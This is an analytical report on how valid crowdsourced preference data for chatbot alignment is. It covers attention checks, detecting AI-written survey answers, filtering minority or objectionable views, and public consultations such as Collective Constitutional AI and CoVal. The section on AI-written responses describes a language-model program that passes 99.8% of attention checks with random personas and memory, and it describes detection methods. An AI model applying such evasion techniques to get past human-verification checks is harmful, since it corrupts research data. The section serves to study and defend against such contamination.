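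Response times support fewer conclusions. A contributor who chooses between two 300-word replies after five seconds hasn't read them. But a moderately fast answer could come from practice or a firm view as easily as from carelessness, and a slow answer isn't necessarily a good one. In Keswani and colleagues' study of kidney allocation, slower participants were less consistent.

Researchers still often rely on speed. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written responses, and 28 of the 44 named unusually fast completion as a sign. Fast completion is better evidence of low effort than of AI use in particular.

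Background data can expose contradictions, but few people contradict themselves. A Pew Research Center study of several online samples found that the share of people who gave an age under 18 rounded to 0%, as did the share who gave an age over 110. In every sample, 1% or less said they had voted in the 2018 midterm election but weren't registered to vote a few months later. Even these answers can be honest, since someone may have moved in between.

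Background data are more useful for showing that an unusual answer follows a pattern. If 60% of the people from one region choose reply B, compared with 15% elsewhere, random answering can't explain the difference. The pattern doesn't show that any one person's answer is valid, because people from that region can click carelessly too. Background data also can't reveal a minority whose members share no trait that the developer recorded.

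### Attention checks and who fails them

An attention check is a question whose answer is obvious to anyone who reads it, such as an instruction to select "disagree". Someone clicking at random among five options passes one check 20% of the time and two checks 4% of the time. Passing suggests that the contributor read the check, but doesn't show that they had an opinion on the next question.

Alvarez, Atkeson and colleagues (2019), in *Paying Attention to Inattentive Survey Respondents*, used checks of this kind to identify inattentive people in an online survey. Inattention was common, and more so among young people and people with less education. Those who failed the checks also answered faster and reported more non-attitudes. The paper concludes that ignoring inattention gives a biased picture of political attitudes.

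Rettig and Blom (2024) found that attention varied with age, gender and education, and also with experience of survey panels and the device a person used. They drew a different practical lesson: removing inattentive people is likely to leave a biased sample, so researchers should shorten their questions instead. The two findings are compatible. Careless answers distort a result, and the people who give them aren't a random slice of the population. (The next section deals with the cost of removing people wrongly.)

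A developer can't judge from a failed check alone how likely it is that the person was careless, because that also depends on how often attentive people fail it. Suppose 10% of contributors are careless, whatever their schooling, and 80% of those fail the check. Because the instruction is long and awkward, 5% of attentive people with more schooling also fail, as do 15% of attentive people with less. Among those who fail, 64% of the people with more schooling are careless, compared with 37% of the people with less. Most of the people with less schooling who fail the check were therefore paying attention.

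Differences in failure rates can therefore come from inattention or from a badly written check, and the rates alone don't show which. Morning Consult's *Using Effective Attention Checks in Surveys*, a polling company's account of its own tests, describes one check that more than half of respondents failed. Many of them selected only one of the two items they were told to pick, which suggests that they had read at least part of the instruction.

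### Why traits can predict failed checks but not inconsistency

These results seem to conflict with Ghafouri and colleagues' finding that contributors' traits did not predict inconsistency. In their model of harm ratings in PluriHarms, each step up in education was associated with a 0.008 increase in the inconsistency ratio (standard error 0.009). Differences between contributors that the traits did not explain had a standard deviation of about 0.09. Their results for PRISM were broadly similar.

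The studies measure different things. An attention check shows whether someone read an instruction. The inconsistency ratio depends on how someone's ratings vary within a theme, so a careful reader can score high on it. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. Education could affect whether someone reads the question without affecting how consistently they judge it.

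Selection may also hide part of the education gap. If a project screens contributors with attention checks, many of the people who would have failed never enter the dataset.

A difference in failure rates between groups can also be large enough to bias a survey but still be useless for screening. Suppose 20% of people with less schooling fail a check, compared with 10% of everyone else. Removing everyone who fails would bias the sample. But rejecting all applicants with less schooling would exclude four people who would have passed for every one who would have failed.

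The finding about traits is also imprecise, because the model covered only 97 people. The 95% confidence interval for education extends to about 0.026 per step, so over five steps the effect could be as large as 0.13, more than the standard deviation between contributors. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that small effects remain possible, and their data don't show that carelessness is equally common in every group.

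### AI-written survey responses

All of these checks assume that answering coherently takes a person some effort. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (*PNAS*, 2025), Westwood tested that assumption by building a program that uses a language model to complete surveys. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which included instructions to follow, logic puzzles and questions meant to expose software. Each trial used a new, randomly generated persona with traits such as age, education and income.

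The program also kept a record of its earlier answers, so repeated items are a poor way to detect it, since software with a memory can be more consistent than a person. Checking background data works no better, because older personas reported having grown-up children and personas with higher incomes reported higher rents. The program did know more than most people. It named 75% of US state capitals correctly, though personas with little schooling scored much lower than those with postgraduate degrees.

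Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing a survey's checks is much easier than keeping an account on a commercial panel. They distinguish people who use a chatbot to help with an answer, software that completes a survey when someone gives it the link, and software that keeps a panel account and takes surveys by itself. Westwood demonstrated the second. On a managed panel, an account would also need a believable history and would have to pass checks on devices and on patterns across surveys. They add that Westwood withheld his code, so other researchers can't reproduce the pass rate.

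Two of the five researchers who wrote the reply have ties to Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants. Andrew Gordon works there, and David Rothschild used to advise it. *PNAS* rejected the reply in May 2026, and the researchers then published it as submitted. The reply contains no new data on how often software gets through, but it rightly distinguishes what a program can do, which the 99.8% pass rate measures, from the share of contaminated data, which depends on how many people use such a program.

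Estimates of the share of AI-written responses differ greatly between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people in July and August 2025 and looked for AI-written answers by recording keystrokes, pasting and switches between browser tabs. They suspected AI use in under 10% of responses from Prolific and over 80% from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They found no software taking the survey by itself. They could not confirm their suspicions, and the recordings don't show what the AI was used for. A response is valid if someone chooses reply B and then asks a chatbot to tidy up the explanation, but not if they ask the chatbot which reply to choose.

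A 2026 preprint described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* compared respondents on online platforms with verified humans. About 2% of the verified humans failed tests for detecting AI, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on Mechanical Turk. If the tests caught every AI response and genuine respondents on the platforms also failed 2% of the time, AI would account for about 4%, 8% and 39% of responses. Both assumptions are optimistic. These estimates are too low if the tests miss some AI responses, and too high if more genuine respondents fail for reasons such as poor English.

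The second possibility does occur. The Association for Psychological Science also reports work by Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, on Mechanical Turk accounts with a record of poor data. When shown pictures of objects that have different names in Indian and American English, 96% of these respondents gave the Indian name, and video interviews confirmed that people were behind such accounts. They were ineligible for surveys of Americans, but their vocabulary would not count against them in a consultation open to people in India.

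AI-written answers make minority views harder to protect, because many of these answers resemble the majority's. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* that they tend to vary less than people's answers and to reflect the dominant patterns in the model's training data. Westwood's program, for example, never endorsed two of the statements on a scale that measures a desire for chaos, whichever persona it had. A filter that rewards agreement with the majority would keep many such responses while removing sincere dissenters. Westwood also showed that instructions to the program could shift the results of a poll, so an operator could use software to fake support for a minority view as well as for a majority one.

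### How well newer checks work

Different checks catch different responses. In one study that Rilla and colleagues ran on Prolific, 2.7% of participants received a low score from software that rates how human their behaviour looks, 4.7% tried to copy or paste text, and 1.6% (16 people) followed an instruction hidden from human readers. Only two of those 16 also had a low behaviour score. Several participants who passed all these checks gave identical nonsensical answers, which the researchers noticed only by comparing responses.

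Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*. They had nine AI set-ups complete the same survey 40 times each and compared these 360 runs with answers from 3,242 people on Prolific. Every set-up failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught all nine. The set-ups ranged from free programs running on a home computer to a commercial service costing $1.81 per survey. The free ones were competitive with the commercial ones, which weakens the argument that cost will keep such software out of surveys.

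Written answers distinguished the software from people best. The researchers converted the answers to numbers that represent their meaning, then measured how far each set-up's average was from the human average. These gaps were far larger than those for timing or ratings on a scale. Most preference data consist of clicks, so a developer who wants this evidence must also ask for a sentence of explanation.

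The researchers didn't test a filter, and a gap between averages doesn't show how many individual answers one would classify correctly. Judging one person by distance from the average is also risky, because someone who has a rare opinion or writes in a second language may be further from the typical answer than a chatbot is. Comparing a suspect answer with samples of AI text would be safer than removing the answers furthest from the human average.

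The researchers recommend that platforms verify identities and accounts more strictly. That would make it harder for one person to run ten accounts, the case the 20 questions could not resolve. It would do less to stop a verified contributor from letting software answer the survey.

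## Whether sincere but objectionable preferences should count

Suppose a developer asks 100 people how a chatbot should reply when a user mentions a small religious minority. Twelve of them choose a reply that mocks the minority's members as stupid and dirty. All twelve are real people with one account each. They read the question, give a reason that fits their choice, and choose the same reply a month later, so their responses are valid by every test in the previous sections.

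People may still want to call sincere but objectionable responses "invalid", because the word can mean either that a response doesn't express a real preference or that the preference shouldn't influence the system. Repeated questions and attention checks help to establish whether a preference is real, but not whether it should influence the system, which depends on why the developer asked and on what people owe to one another.

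### What contributors are there to do

Coyne distinguishes three roles for contributors. In one, the extension model, they apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to settle. If a contributor and the designers disagree, the designers have no reason not to overrule the contributor. On such a project, as with InstructGPT, a sincere answer that goes against the designers' wishes is invalid, so the developer can drop the twelve responses without taking a position on prejudice.

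In the evidence model, contributors tell the developer something it doesn't already know, such as whether a stated dose of medicine is correct, or what a community believes or prefers. If the developer wants to know whether mockery harms the minority, the twelve contributors who want mockery are poorly placed to judge. Coyne draws here on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they can know, which is a reason to ask members of the minority. If the developer wants to know what the population prefers, the twelve are part of the finding, and dropping them would wrongly lower the estimate from 12% to zero. But learning that 12% of people want mockery doesn't oblige anyone to provide it.

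In the authority model, contributors decide as representatives of the public. Their answers give designers a reason to act whether or not those answers are correct, as a legislature's vote does. Coyne accepts that a lone annotator has no such standing, but a group could acquire it if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the organisation agrees to be bound. The twelve's votes then count equally, and they lose by 88 to 12. Coyne also suggests that this authority has limits, since a panel's view of what is harmful must still be a reasonable view of harmfulness. A majority for mockery might fail to bind the designers, though Coyne doesn't say where the limit lies.

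Each role leads to different choices about whom to recruit and how to check their work. The table lists Coyne's recommendations and their consequences for people who disagree.

| Role of contributors | Whom to recruit | Checking against the designers' labels | Measuring agreement between contributors | Removing dissenters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would | Suitable | Useful | Justified if they diverge too often |
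| Give evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Suitable only where the designers know the facts | Useful | Justified by lack of knowledge, not by disagreement alone |
| Give evidence about preferences | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Makes the estimate wrong |
| Decide as representatives | A random, representative sample | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Undermines the panel's standing |

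A developer that recruits a representative panel and then removes the twelve for disagreeing with its staff combines authority with extension, which Coyne considers flatly inconsistent. If the company also tells the public that the panel decided, it appears to hand over responsibility for a decision it still controlled, which Coyne calls responsibility laundering. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. The philosopher David Estlund compares political representatives to jurors, whose verdicts should be obeyed both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random.

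Coyne advises developers to split annotation into separate questions and choose the contributors' role in each. Contributors would extend the designers' judgement on matters of style, give evidence of community standards on offensiveness, and exercise authority on political controversies. Mockery of a minority is a hard case for this advice. In a community that mostly despises the minority, an accurate survey would find that most people aren't offended, and a representative panel might vote for mockery too. Neither careful sampling nor the right choice of role protects the minority, so any protection needs a separate argument.

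### Three arguments for leaving some preferences out

Much of that argument comes from debates about utilitarianism, the theory that the right policy is the one that produces the most total welfare. Many utilitarians measure welfare by how far people get what they prefer. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Chang (2000) recounts the philosopher Bernard Williams's objection that if a majority is prejudiced enough to find a minority's mere presence disagreeable, adding up everyone's welfare could favour removing the minority.

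R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, replied that such cases are unrealistic, because no real Nazi's wish to be rid of Jews was intense enough to outweigh the victims' suffering. Chang answers that the wish need not be intense if enough people share it. If each victim loses 500 units of welfare and each prejudiced person gains one, the gains exceed the losses once there are 501 prejudiced people per victim.

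Preference comparisons don't record how much people care, so 51 people with a mild taste for mockery outvote 49 who would find it deeply hurtful. If only 12 in 100 prefer mockery, they have much less effect. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an 88–12 split puts the respectful reply about 2 points ahead, and training will favour it.

The economist John Harsanyi, himself a utilitarian, argued in 1977 that antisocial preferences should not enter the total at all. His argument has five steps:

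1. What is good for a person depends, in the end, on that person's own preferences.
2. The preferences that matter are those the person would have with all the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a calm state of mind.
3. The reason to satisfy other people's preferences is goodwill and sympathy towards them.
4. Goodwill towards one person cannot create a duty to help that person hurt someone else out of ill will.
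5. Preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice therefore have no claim to count.

The second step might change some of the twelve answers, if they rest on false beliefs about the minority. The third step is the most open to dispute. Someone who thinks votes count because citizens are equals, not because others sympathise with them, can accept the rest of the argument and still count the twelve answers. Harsanyi's argument is therefore weakest where contributors act as representatives.

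Harsanyi excluded hostile preferences but still counted the people who hold them as members of the moral community. For a developer, that means deleting the answer about the minority and keeping the same person's answers about medical advice or tone. Harsanyi's argument does not justify banning the contributor.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to counting a wider class of preferences, which he called external. As BLTC Research's *Preference* summarises his *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), a personal preference is about what I do or get, and an external preference is about what other people do or get. Dworkin argued that counting external preferences counts some people twice, and so violates the right everyone has to equal consideration when goods and opportunities are distributed.

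Suppose a developer can add support for one of two languages. Of 100 contributors, 40 speak language A, 30 speak language B, and 30 speak neither. If people vote only for what they would use, A wins by 40 to 30. But if 15 of those who speak neither vote for B because they dislike the speakers of A, B wins by 45 to 40. The 30 speakers of B have then counted as if there were 45 of them, and the speakers of A have lost because others dislike them.

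This explains what is unfair about prejudice in a vote, but a filter based on it would remove far too much preference data. Almost any answer, even a kind one, about how a chatbot should treat other users is an external preference. If three of the 88 people who chose the respectful reply belong to the minority, the other 85 may have been thinking only of how the chatbot treats other people, in which case the filter would remove their answers. It would keep the answer of a contributor who wants to read the mocking jokes himself, because that preference is personal. Chang treats personal preferences that rest on external ones as a separate problem.

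The political theorist Robert Goodin tried to show that people's own preferences can justify ignoring some of what they ask for. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, gives five grounds for this:

- People's choices can misreport what they want, for example because they lack information.
- People may agree to give up meddlesome wishes if everyone else does too.
- Some people wish they didn't have a particular desire, such as one they are ashamed of.
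- A desire may commit someone to another that they don't acknowledge.
- Counting preferences at all may rest on a sympathy or respect that rules out counting cruel ones, as Harsanyi argued.

Few of these grounds apply to the twelve contributors, who aren't confused or ashamed. Mutual restraint works between groups that might each become a target, but Goodin concedes that a majority will never need some persistent minorities to restrain themselves, and that only moral principle explains why it would protect them. The appeal to unacknowledged desires relies on the claim that sadists enjoy humiliating people only because society recognises their victims' dignity. Someone who just enjoys a tasteless joke need not care about that. That leaves Harsanyi's argument, or a moral principle that the twelve may not share.

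Goodin also observed that people partly filter their own preferences when they decide together. He cites anthropologists' reports from Thailand that villagers often voted differently on public works than they had said they would, as discussion at village meetings gave more prominence to the community's interests. A developer could apply this by asking contributors, after a discussion, what the chatbot should do for everybody rather than which reply they each enjoy. But it is hard to tell whether discussion changes prejudiced views or only teaches people to keep them quiet.

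### Who decides, and is the argument circular?

Someone has to decide which answers are malicious. If the developer's staff decide, a panel meant to represent the public will instead reflect the staff's views on the questions where the two groups differ most. Leaving the decision to the majority can be worse. In a country where most contributors disapprove of homosexuality, they might call it offensive to ask for gay couples to be treated like any other couple, and the filter would remove the view it was meant to protect.

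Goodin's safeguard is that officials who override voters must face those voters at the next election. A company's contributors have no similar power over it. They can complain or use another product, but only if they know that the company left their answers out.

The argument also risks being circular. To delete the twelve answers because they are demeaning, the developer must already have decided that the chatbot should not demean the minority. Asking contributors would then show only how many disagree. Harsanyi partly avoids this problem because his test concerns the motive behind a preference, not the result it would produce. But a click doesn't reveal a motive. One of the twelve might dislike the minority, while another might want a chatbot that mocks every religion equally and have seen a question about only one. A written reason would help to tell them apart, though hostile people can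 learn which reasons sound acceptable. Harsanyi cited the philosopher Leonard Nelson's earlier attempt to separate legitimate from illegitimate interests, but noted that Nelson had offered no clear formal criterion.

### Limiting outcomes instead of filtering answers

A developer who has already decided against mockery can set a rule that the chatbot does not demean people for their religion, however many contributors want it to. Goodin calls this an output filter because it removes an option regardless of its support. An input filter instead excludes certain preferences from the count. Dworkin thought the unfairness lay in the inputs, but his remedy, individual rights, is an output filter that blocks decisions external preferences probably produced.

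The output rule doesn't require anyone to guess a contributor's motive, and it applies equally whether 12 people or 88 voted for mockery. It also covers demeaning replies that the model learned from its original training text, which filtering contributors' answers can't remove.

However, under this rule, prejudice can still affect the choice among the remaining options. Suppose 100 people compare three replies to a question about the minority's main festival: a mocking one, a curt one, and a full, helpful one.

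| Contributors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 who dislike the minority | Mocking | Curt | Full |
| 30 who like short replies | Curt | Full | Mocking |
| 40 who like detail | Full | Curt | Mocking |

If the developer bans the mocking reply but counts everyone, the curt reply beats the full one by 60 to 40, so users who ask about this festival avoid the insult but still get a worse answer. If the developer also leaves out the thirty people who dislike the minority, the full reply wins by 40 to 30.

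Excluding those thirty could also be a mistake, since some of them may prefer short replies on any subject. The developer can check by asking them to choose between a full and a curt reply about another religion's festival. If they choose the full reply there but the curt one here, hostility is a likely explanation, and the developer has grounds for discounting this one comparison. This requires extra questions, but it gives much better evidence of prejudice than a single choice does.

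Goodin has a further objection to relying on output filters: officially counting a degrading preference already shows disrespect to its target, even if nothing comes of it. How much this matters depends on who can see the count. In a private file of comparisons, few members of the minority would ever know. In a public consultation where participants read and vote on one another's statements, the insult reaches them directly. (The teams behind Collective Constitutional AI and the CoVal dataset removed hateful statements, as the next section describes.)

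### OpenAI's public consultation

OpenAI used something close to an output filter when it consulted the public on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant was given between five and 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four replies to each prompt, and explained the choices. OpenAI then had a language model rank the same replies by the Model Spec, to see where its rankings differed from the participants'.

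Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average. The average doesn't show whether most people disagreed occasionally or a few disagreed almost always. Disagreement clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The rankings also depended on how the model interpreted the Model Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that a different model could interpret it differently.

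Researchers and a language model separately turned the disagreements into proposals for changing the document. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others, and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic. It declined to allow more political content tailored to individuals, despite substantial support, because of the risk of large-scale targeting. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but the company deferred this until it had done more research and product work.

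OpenAI did not need to call the participants' preferences malicious in any of these cases. Someone can reasonably want a campaign message written for one undecided neighbour without having considered what happens when a campaign orders a million such messages. OpenAI notes that its prompts showed cases in isolation, so participants had little reason to weigh such effects. Participants might have changed their minds if they had heard about these effects, as Harsanyi's second step would require, but OpenAI did not go back and ask them about its final proposals.

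In Coyne's terms, the participants gave evidence of their preferences and OpenAI kept the power to decide. OpenAI described greater legitimacy as a key goal, but the panel was not an authority, because the company never agreed to be bound by the result. It was open about this, and said that proposals to change higher-level rules were less likely to succeed. OpenAI also concentrated on preferences that participants shared, so minority views had little chance of becoming proposals.

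### Rejecting a preference openly or removing it first

OpenAI published its data as well as its conclusions, so outsiders can examine how much support the rejected proposals had. Removing those answers beforehand would have hidden that support and made the public seem to agree with the company more than it did. Rejecting proposals openly also keeps a company responsible for its decision. If it reports that, say, 12% of participants wanted something and explains why it refused, it has to defend its reasons, which it could avoid by deleting those answers and presenting its decision as everyone's.

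Publishing objectionable preferences may hurt the people they target and encourage those who share them, for example through a headline that a third of contributors want a chatbot to mock a minority. A developer can reduce the harm by reporting the number and general subject of such responses without reprinting the insults.

Open rejection also requires a result that reviewers can read. A consultation on rules produces written proposals, so reviewers can reject one and keep the rest, but a reward model produces only scores. The thirty people who dislike the minority might lower the score of every full reply about its festival by a fraction of a point, and reviewers would see no proposal to reject. A developer using comparison data therefore often has to exclude answers before fitting the model. It can keep much of the openness by announcing the criterion in advance, excluding single answers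 instead of whole contributors, and publishing how many it excluded. It can then test the finished model by asking about several religions and comparing how full and friendly the replies are.

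## Excluding invalid responses

Excluding a response is appropriate when it reflects no judgement and the developer can identify it. In practice, filters miss some invalid responses and remove some valid ones, so exclusion can move a result closer to contributors' views or further from them.

### How random answers inflate small minorities

Suppose 1,000 contributors vote yes or no on whether a chatbot should report suspected crimes to the police. Of these, 900 give valid answers and 100 choose at random. If 20% of the valid answers and about half of the random ones are yes, the developer counts about 230 yes answers (180 valid and 50 random), or 23% of the total.

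Random answers distort a rarer view much more. If only 2% of the valid contributors say yes, the developer counts 18 sincere yes answers and 50 random ones, which together make up 6.8% of the total. The view then looks more than three times as common as it is, and only about a quarter of its apparent supporters hold it. If the developer asked all 68 for their reasons, most would have none to give because they had answered at random.

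Let p be the share of valid contributors who say yes, e the share of all responses that are invalid, and r the share of invalid responses that say yes. Then

$$\text{observed share} = (1-e)\,p + e\,r$$

A developer who knows e and r can solve this for p, and so correct the total without removing anyone:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed share} - e\,r}{1-e}$$

For the rarer view, this gives (0.068 − 0.05)/0.9, or 2%. Robust DPO applies the same correction to comparisons, with r fixed at one half.

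One way to estimate e and r is to add two check questions, one that attentive people should answer yes and one they should answer no. If 5% of contributors get each one wrong, then e(1 − r) and er are both 5%, so e is 10% and r is 50%. This assumes that attentive people make no mistakes on the check questions and that invalid responders answer them the same way they answer other questions.

A small mistake in e matters much more for a tiny minority than for a large one. If the developer puts e at 12% instead of 10%, the corrected figure for the 20% view is 19.3%, but the figure for the 2% view drops to 0.9%. If the developer puts e at 8%, the figure for the 2% view rises to 3.0%. Chance also causes errors, even when e and r are exactly right. The number of coin-flippers who say yes has a standard deviation of 5, so the corrected count of sincere supporters will often be as low as 13 or as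 high as 23.

The correction also produces only a total. It can't identify which 18 of the 68 respondents are sincere, so a developer who wants to read the sincere respondents' comments or model their other preferences still needs a filter.

### What an imperfect filter costs

Suppose a filter removes 90% of the random responders, 5% of the majority and 30% of the people who hold the 20% view.

| Contributors | Before | Removed | After | Say yes after filtering |
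|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 720 | 36 | 684 | 0 |
| Minority | 180 | 54 | 126 | 126 |
| Random responders | 100 | 90 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 180 | 820 | 131 |

After filtering, the view's share is 131 out of 820, or 16%. The true share is 20%, so the filtered result is four points too low, while the unfiltered result was three points too high. Half of the 180 people the filter removed had given valid answers.

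The filter makes the result less accurate because it removes the minority at six times the rate of the majority. If it removed 7% of the minority instead of 30%, the result would be almost exactly 20%. With the other rates unchanged, filtering brings the result closer to the truth if it removes less than about 24% of the minority.

The original filter would help with the 2% view. About 13 sincere supporters and five people who answered at random would remain among 860 people, so the estimate would also be 2%. This accuracy is partly luck, since the remaining random answers happen to replace the sincere ones that the filter removed. But about 72% of the apparent supporters would now be sincere, up from 26%. A developer who wants to find and question people with a rare view may therefore have good reason to use a filter, even if it would distort an estimate of a larger minority.

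### Filters that look for unusual answers

A filter that looks for people who answer differently from everyone else is likely to remove minorities at a higher rate. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three such filters on two datasets in which earlier researchers had marked some contributors as spammers. In DICES-350, 123 people rated the same 350 items for harm, and the researchers had marked 19 of the raters. In the other dataset, 207 Mechanical Turk workers answered 16 survey questions about their experiences, and the researchers had marked 40 of the workers.

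Fleisig and colleagues ranked people by each of three scores and removed progressively more people from the bottom of each ranking. The first score was a person's average agreement with the others, corrected for chance. The second, CrowdTruth, also relies on agreement but penalises disagreement less on ambiguous items. The third came from MACE, a statistical model that estimates how often each person gives the correct answer instead of spamming.

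In the survey, no filter at any setting classified people as spammers or non-spammers more accurately than removing nobody. Removing a spammer raises accuracy and removing anyone else lowers it by the same amount, so spammers never made up more than half of the people removed. In DICES-350, MACE and the simple agreement score were more accurate than removing nobody, but only while they removed fewer than 10% of contributors. CrowdTruth quickly became less accurate than removing nobody as it removed more contributors.

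Fleisig and colleagues conclude that removing fewer than 5% of contributors works best. Beyond that, every filter eventually moved the average ratings further from those of the valid contributors. The share of contributors marked as spammers was much higher, at 15% in one dataset and 19% in the other, so a developer who follows this advice will leave most of the spam in.

The filters did poorly because most real spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. When the researchers added artificial spammers, all three filters detected random clicking well but mostly missed spammers who always chose the most common answer, because such spammers agree with other people fairly often. MACE detected them perfectly in DICES-350 but missed them in the survey.

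Invalid responders who repeat one answer also distort estimates differently from those who answer at random. If the 100 invalid responders in the earlier example all say no, the measured share for the 2% view is 1.8%, and if they all say yes, it is 11.8%. A developer who assumes that they chose yes or no with equal probability would correct both figures wrongly.

The evidence is thin because only two of the 22 datasets the researchers considered were available and still included the spammers' responses. The original markings could also be wrong. Even so, the result fits the reasoning about agreement in the earlier example of 20 questions. A developer can instead filter on each person's own consistency, which avoids comparing people with the majority, but this can change results too. In the simulated panels, it reportedly flipped 18.6% of verdicts.

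Disagreement is a poor sign of error in comparisons as well. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, relabelled part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and looked for the causes of unreliable labels. They attributed only 2% of the cases where their annotators disagreed to clear mistakes, such as preferring a reply about board games when the user had asked for other ideas for a date.

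They attributed 28% of the disagreement to subjective questions, 29% to different criteria and 37% to different thresholds for the same criterion. In one example, a user asks what to do in San Diego, and the better reply depends on whether the reader would rather visit Legoland or go shopping. If these judgements are right, 94% of the items removed by a filter that deleted every low-agreement item in the sample would reflect differences of taste or standards. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, a 2023 study of how dataset builders control quality, recommends that developers find out why people disagree before filtering on agreement, and that they clarify guidelines in preference to deleting items.

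### Moderation in Collective Constitutional AI

When contributors write statements instead of choosing between replies, a developer can remove a statement because it is unusable or because too few people support it. Being unusable may be a sign that a response is invalid, but low support is not. Two public projects removed statements on each of these grounds.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how researchers at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked the US public for principles to train a chatbot. They recruited 1,002 adults, representative of the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants used a version of Polis, an online platform where people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's.

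Huang and colleagues began excluding people during recruitment. They turned away anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because an earlier pilot without this screening had produced poor data. They assumed that the screening would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. However, about two in five had not, and matching the sample by age and income can't restore the views of people who knew nothing about the technology but would still be affected by it.

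To prevent unusable statements, the team also required participants to vote on at least 30 statements, or all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own. This reduced duplicates and nonsense without excluding anyone's opinion.

Participants submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation. The moderators removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful or offensive, irrelevant, or too badly worded to understand. When possible, they rewrote a statement instead of deleting it. For example, they turned "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about how the AI should treat users.

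The project therefore dropped about three-quarters of its statements but a smaller share of the opinions in them. If ten people write that the AI should be honest, the moderators can delete nine copies, and everyone can still vote on the tenth. Deleting nonsense also removes few real opinions. Deleting a hateful statement, however, may remove a view its author meant, so the case for doing so rests on the arguments in the previous section.

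Relevance is the least clear of the five grounds. The moderators removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because training on principles could not give the model a way to report it. They were right that the statement could not serve as a principle, but the participant who wrote it had answered the question sincerely, and others might have agreed. A developer can keep such a statement out of training and still let people vote on it, which would show how many of them want something the project can't deliver.

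After the vote, the team ranked the remaining statements by group-aware consensus, a score that favours statements with support in every opinion group. It then selected statements from the top down until they covered 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. This step removed even clear and relevant statements if they had too little support. The team published anonymised data and the selection code, so outsiders can try a different cut-off.

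### Two versions of CoVal

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) makes the two kinds of removal easier to tell apart, because OpenAI released one dataset from before the selection for popularity and another from after it. The data come from the public consultation that OpenAI used to review its Model Spec. Participants ranked the replies to each prompt, then rated six criteria for a good reply from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). They could also write their own criteria.

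Language-model classifiers first removed criteria that nobody could apply. Some participants had not followed the instructions and had just written "Yes" or "+1". One criterion asked the model to "be neutral and take a position on one side", which is impossible. The classifiers also removed criteria that were unclear, largely irrelevant or excessively subjective. About 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained, and these make up CoVal-full. (Hatefulness was not among the stated grounds for removal.)

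Most of these decisions have little to do with how many people share a view. The label "excessively subjective" is riskier, since a classifier could apply it to a sincere value that it cannot easily turn into a test. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers' judgements can reflect quirks of the underlying models.

CoVal-full has an average of 15.4 criteria per prompt, and some contradict each other. To make CoVal-core, the researchers used a language model and human review to rewrite every criterion so that meeting it raised a reply's score, merge criteria with the same meaning, and choose up to four compatible ones with high average ratings for each prompt. A criterion could still reward avoiding something, such as implying that poorer people are lazy. About 95% of prompts have four criteria.

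For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, CoVal-full contains one criterion for leaving out religious commentary unless the user requests it and another for including relevant Islamic context. CoVal-core contains neither, but it does include a criterion for using simple analogies, which few people would object to. Choosing compatible criteria for CoVal-core can thus favour uncontroversial points, even when a developer most needs to know about a conflict. Hitzig and colleagues say that CoVal-core often reflects participants' dominant perspectives, which is partly why they released CoVal-full alongside it.

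They then tested whether scores based on the criteria could predict people's rankings of new replies. The test covered 140 prompts and 982 people, of whom 685 had taken part before and 297 were new. Each person ranked three replies per prompt: the favourite from the original study, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten to be generally clearer and more helpful.

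The main measure, concordance, is the share of pairs of replies that the scores put in the same order as the crowd's average ranking. It was 0.75 for CoVal-full and 0.76 for CoVal-core, where guessing would give 0.5. It was lower on the replies from the original study, at 0.61 and 0.58, but the researchers caution that the two sets of replies are hard to compare.

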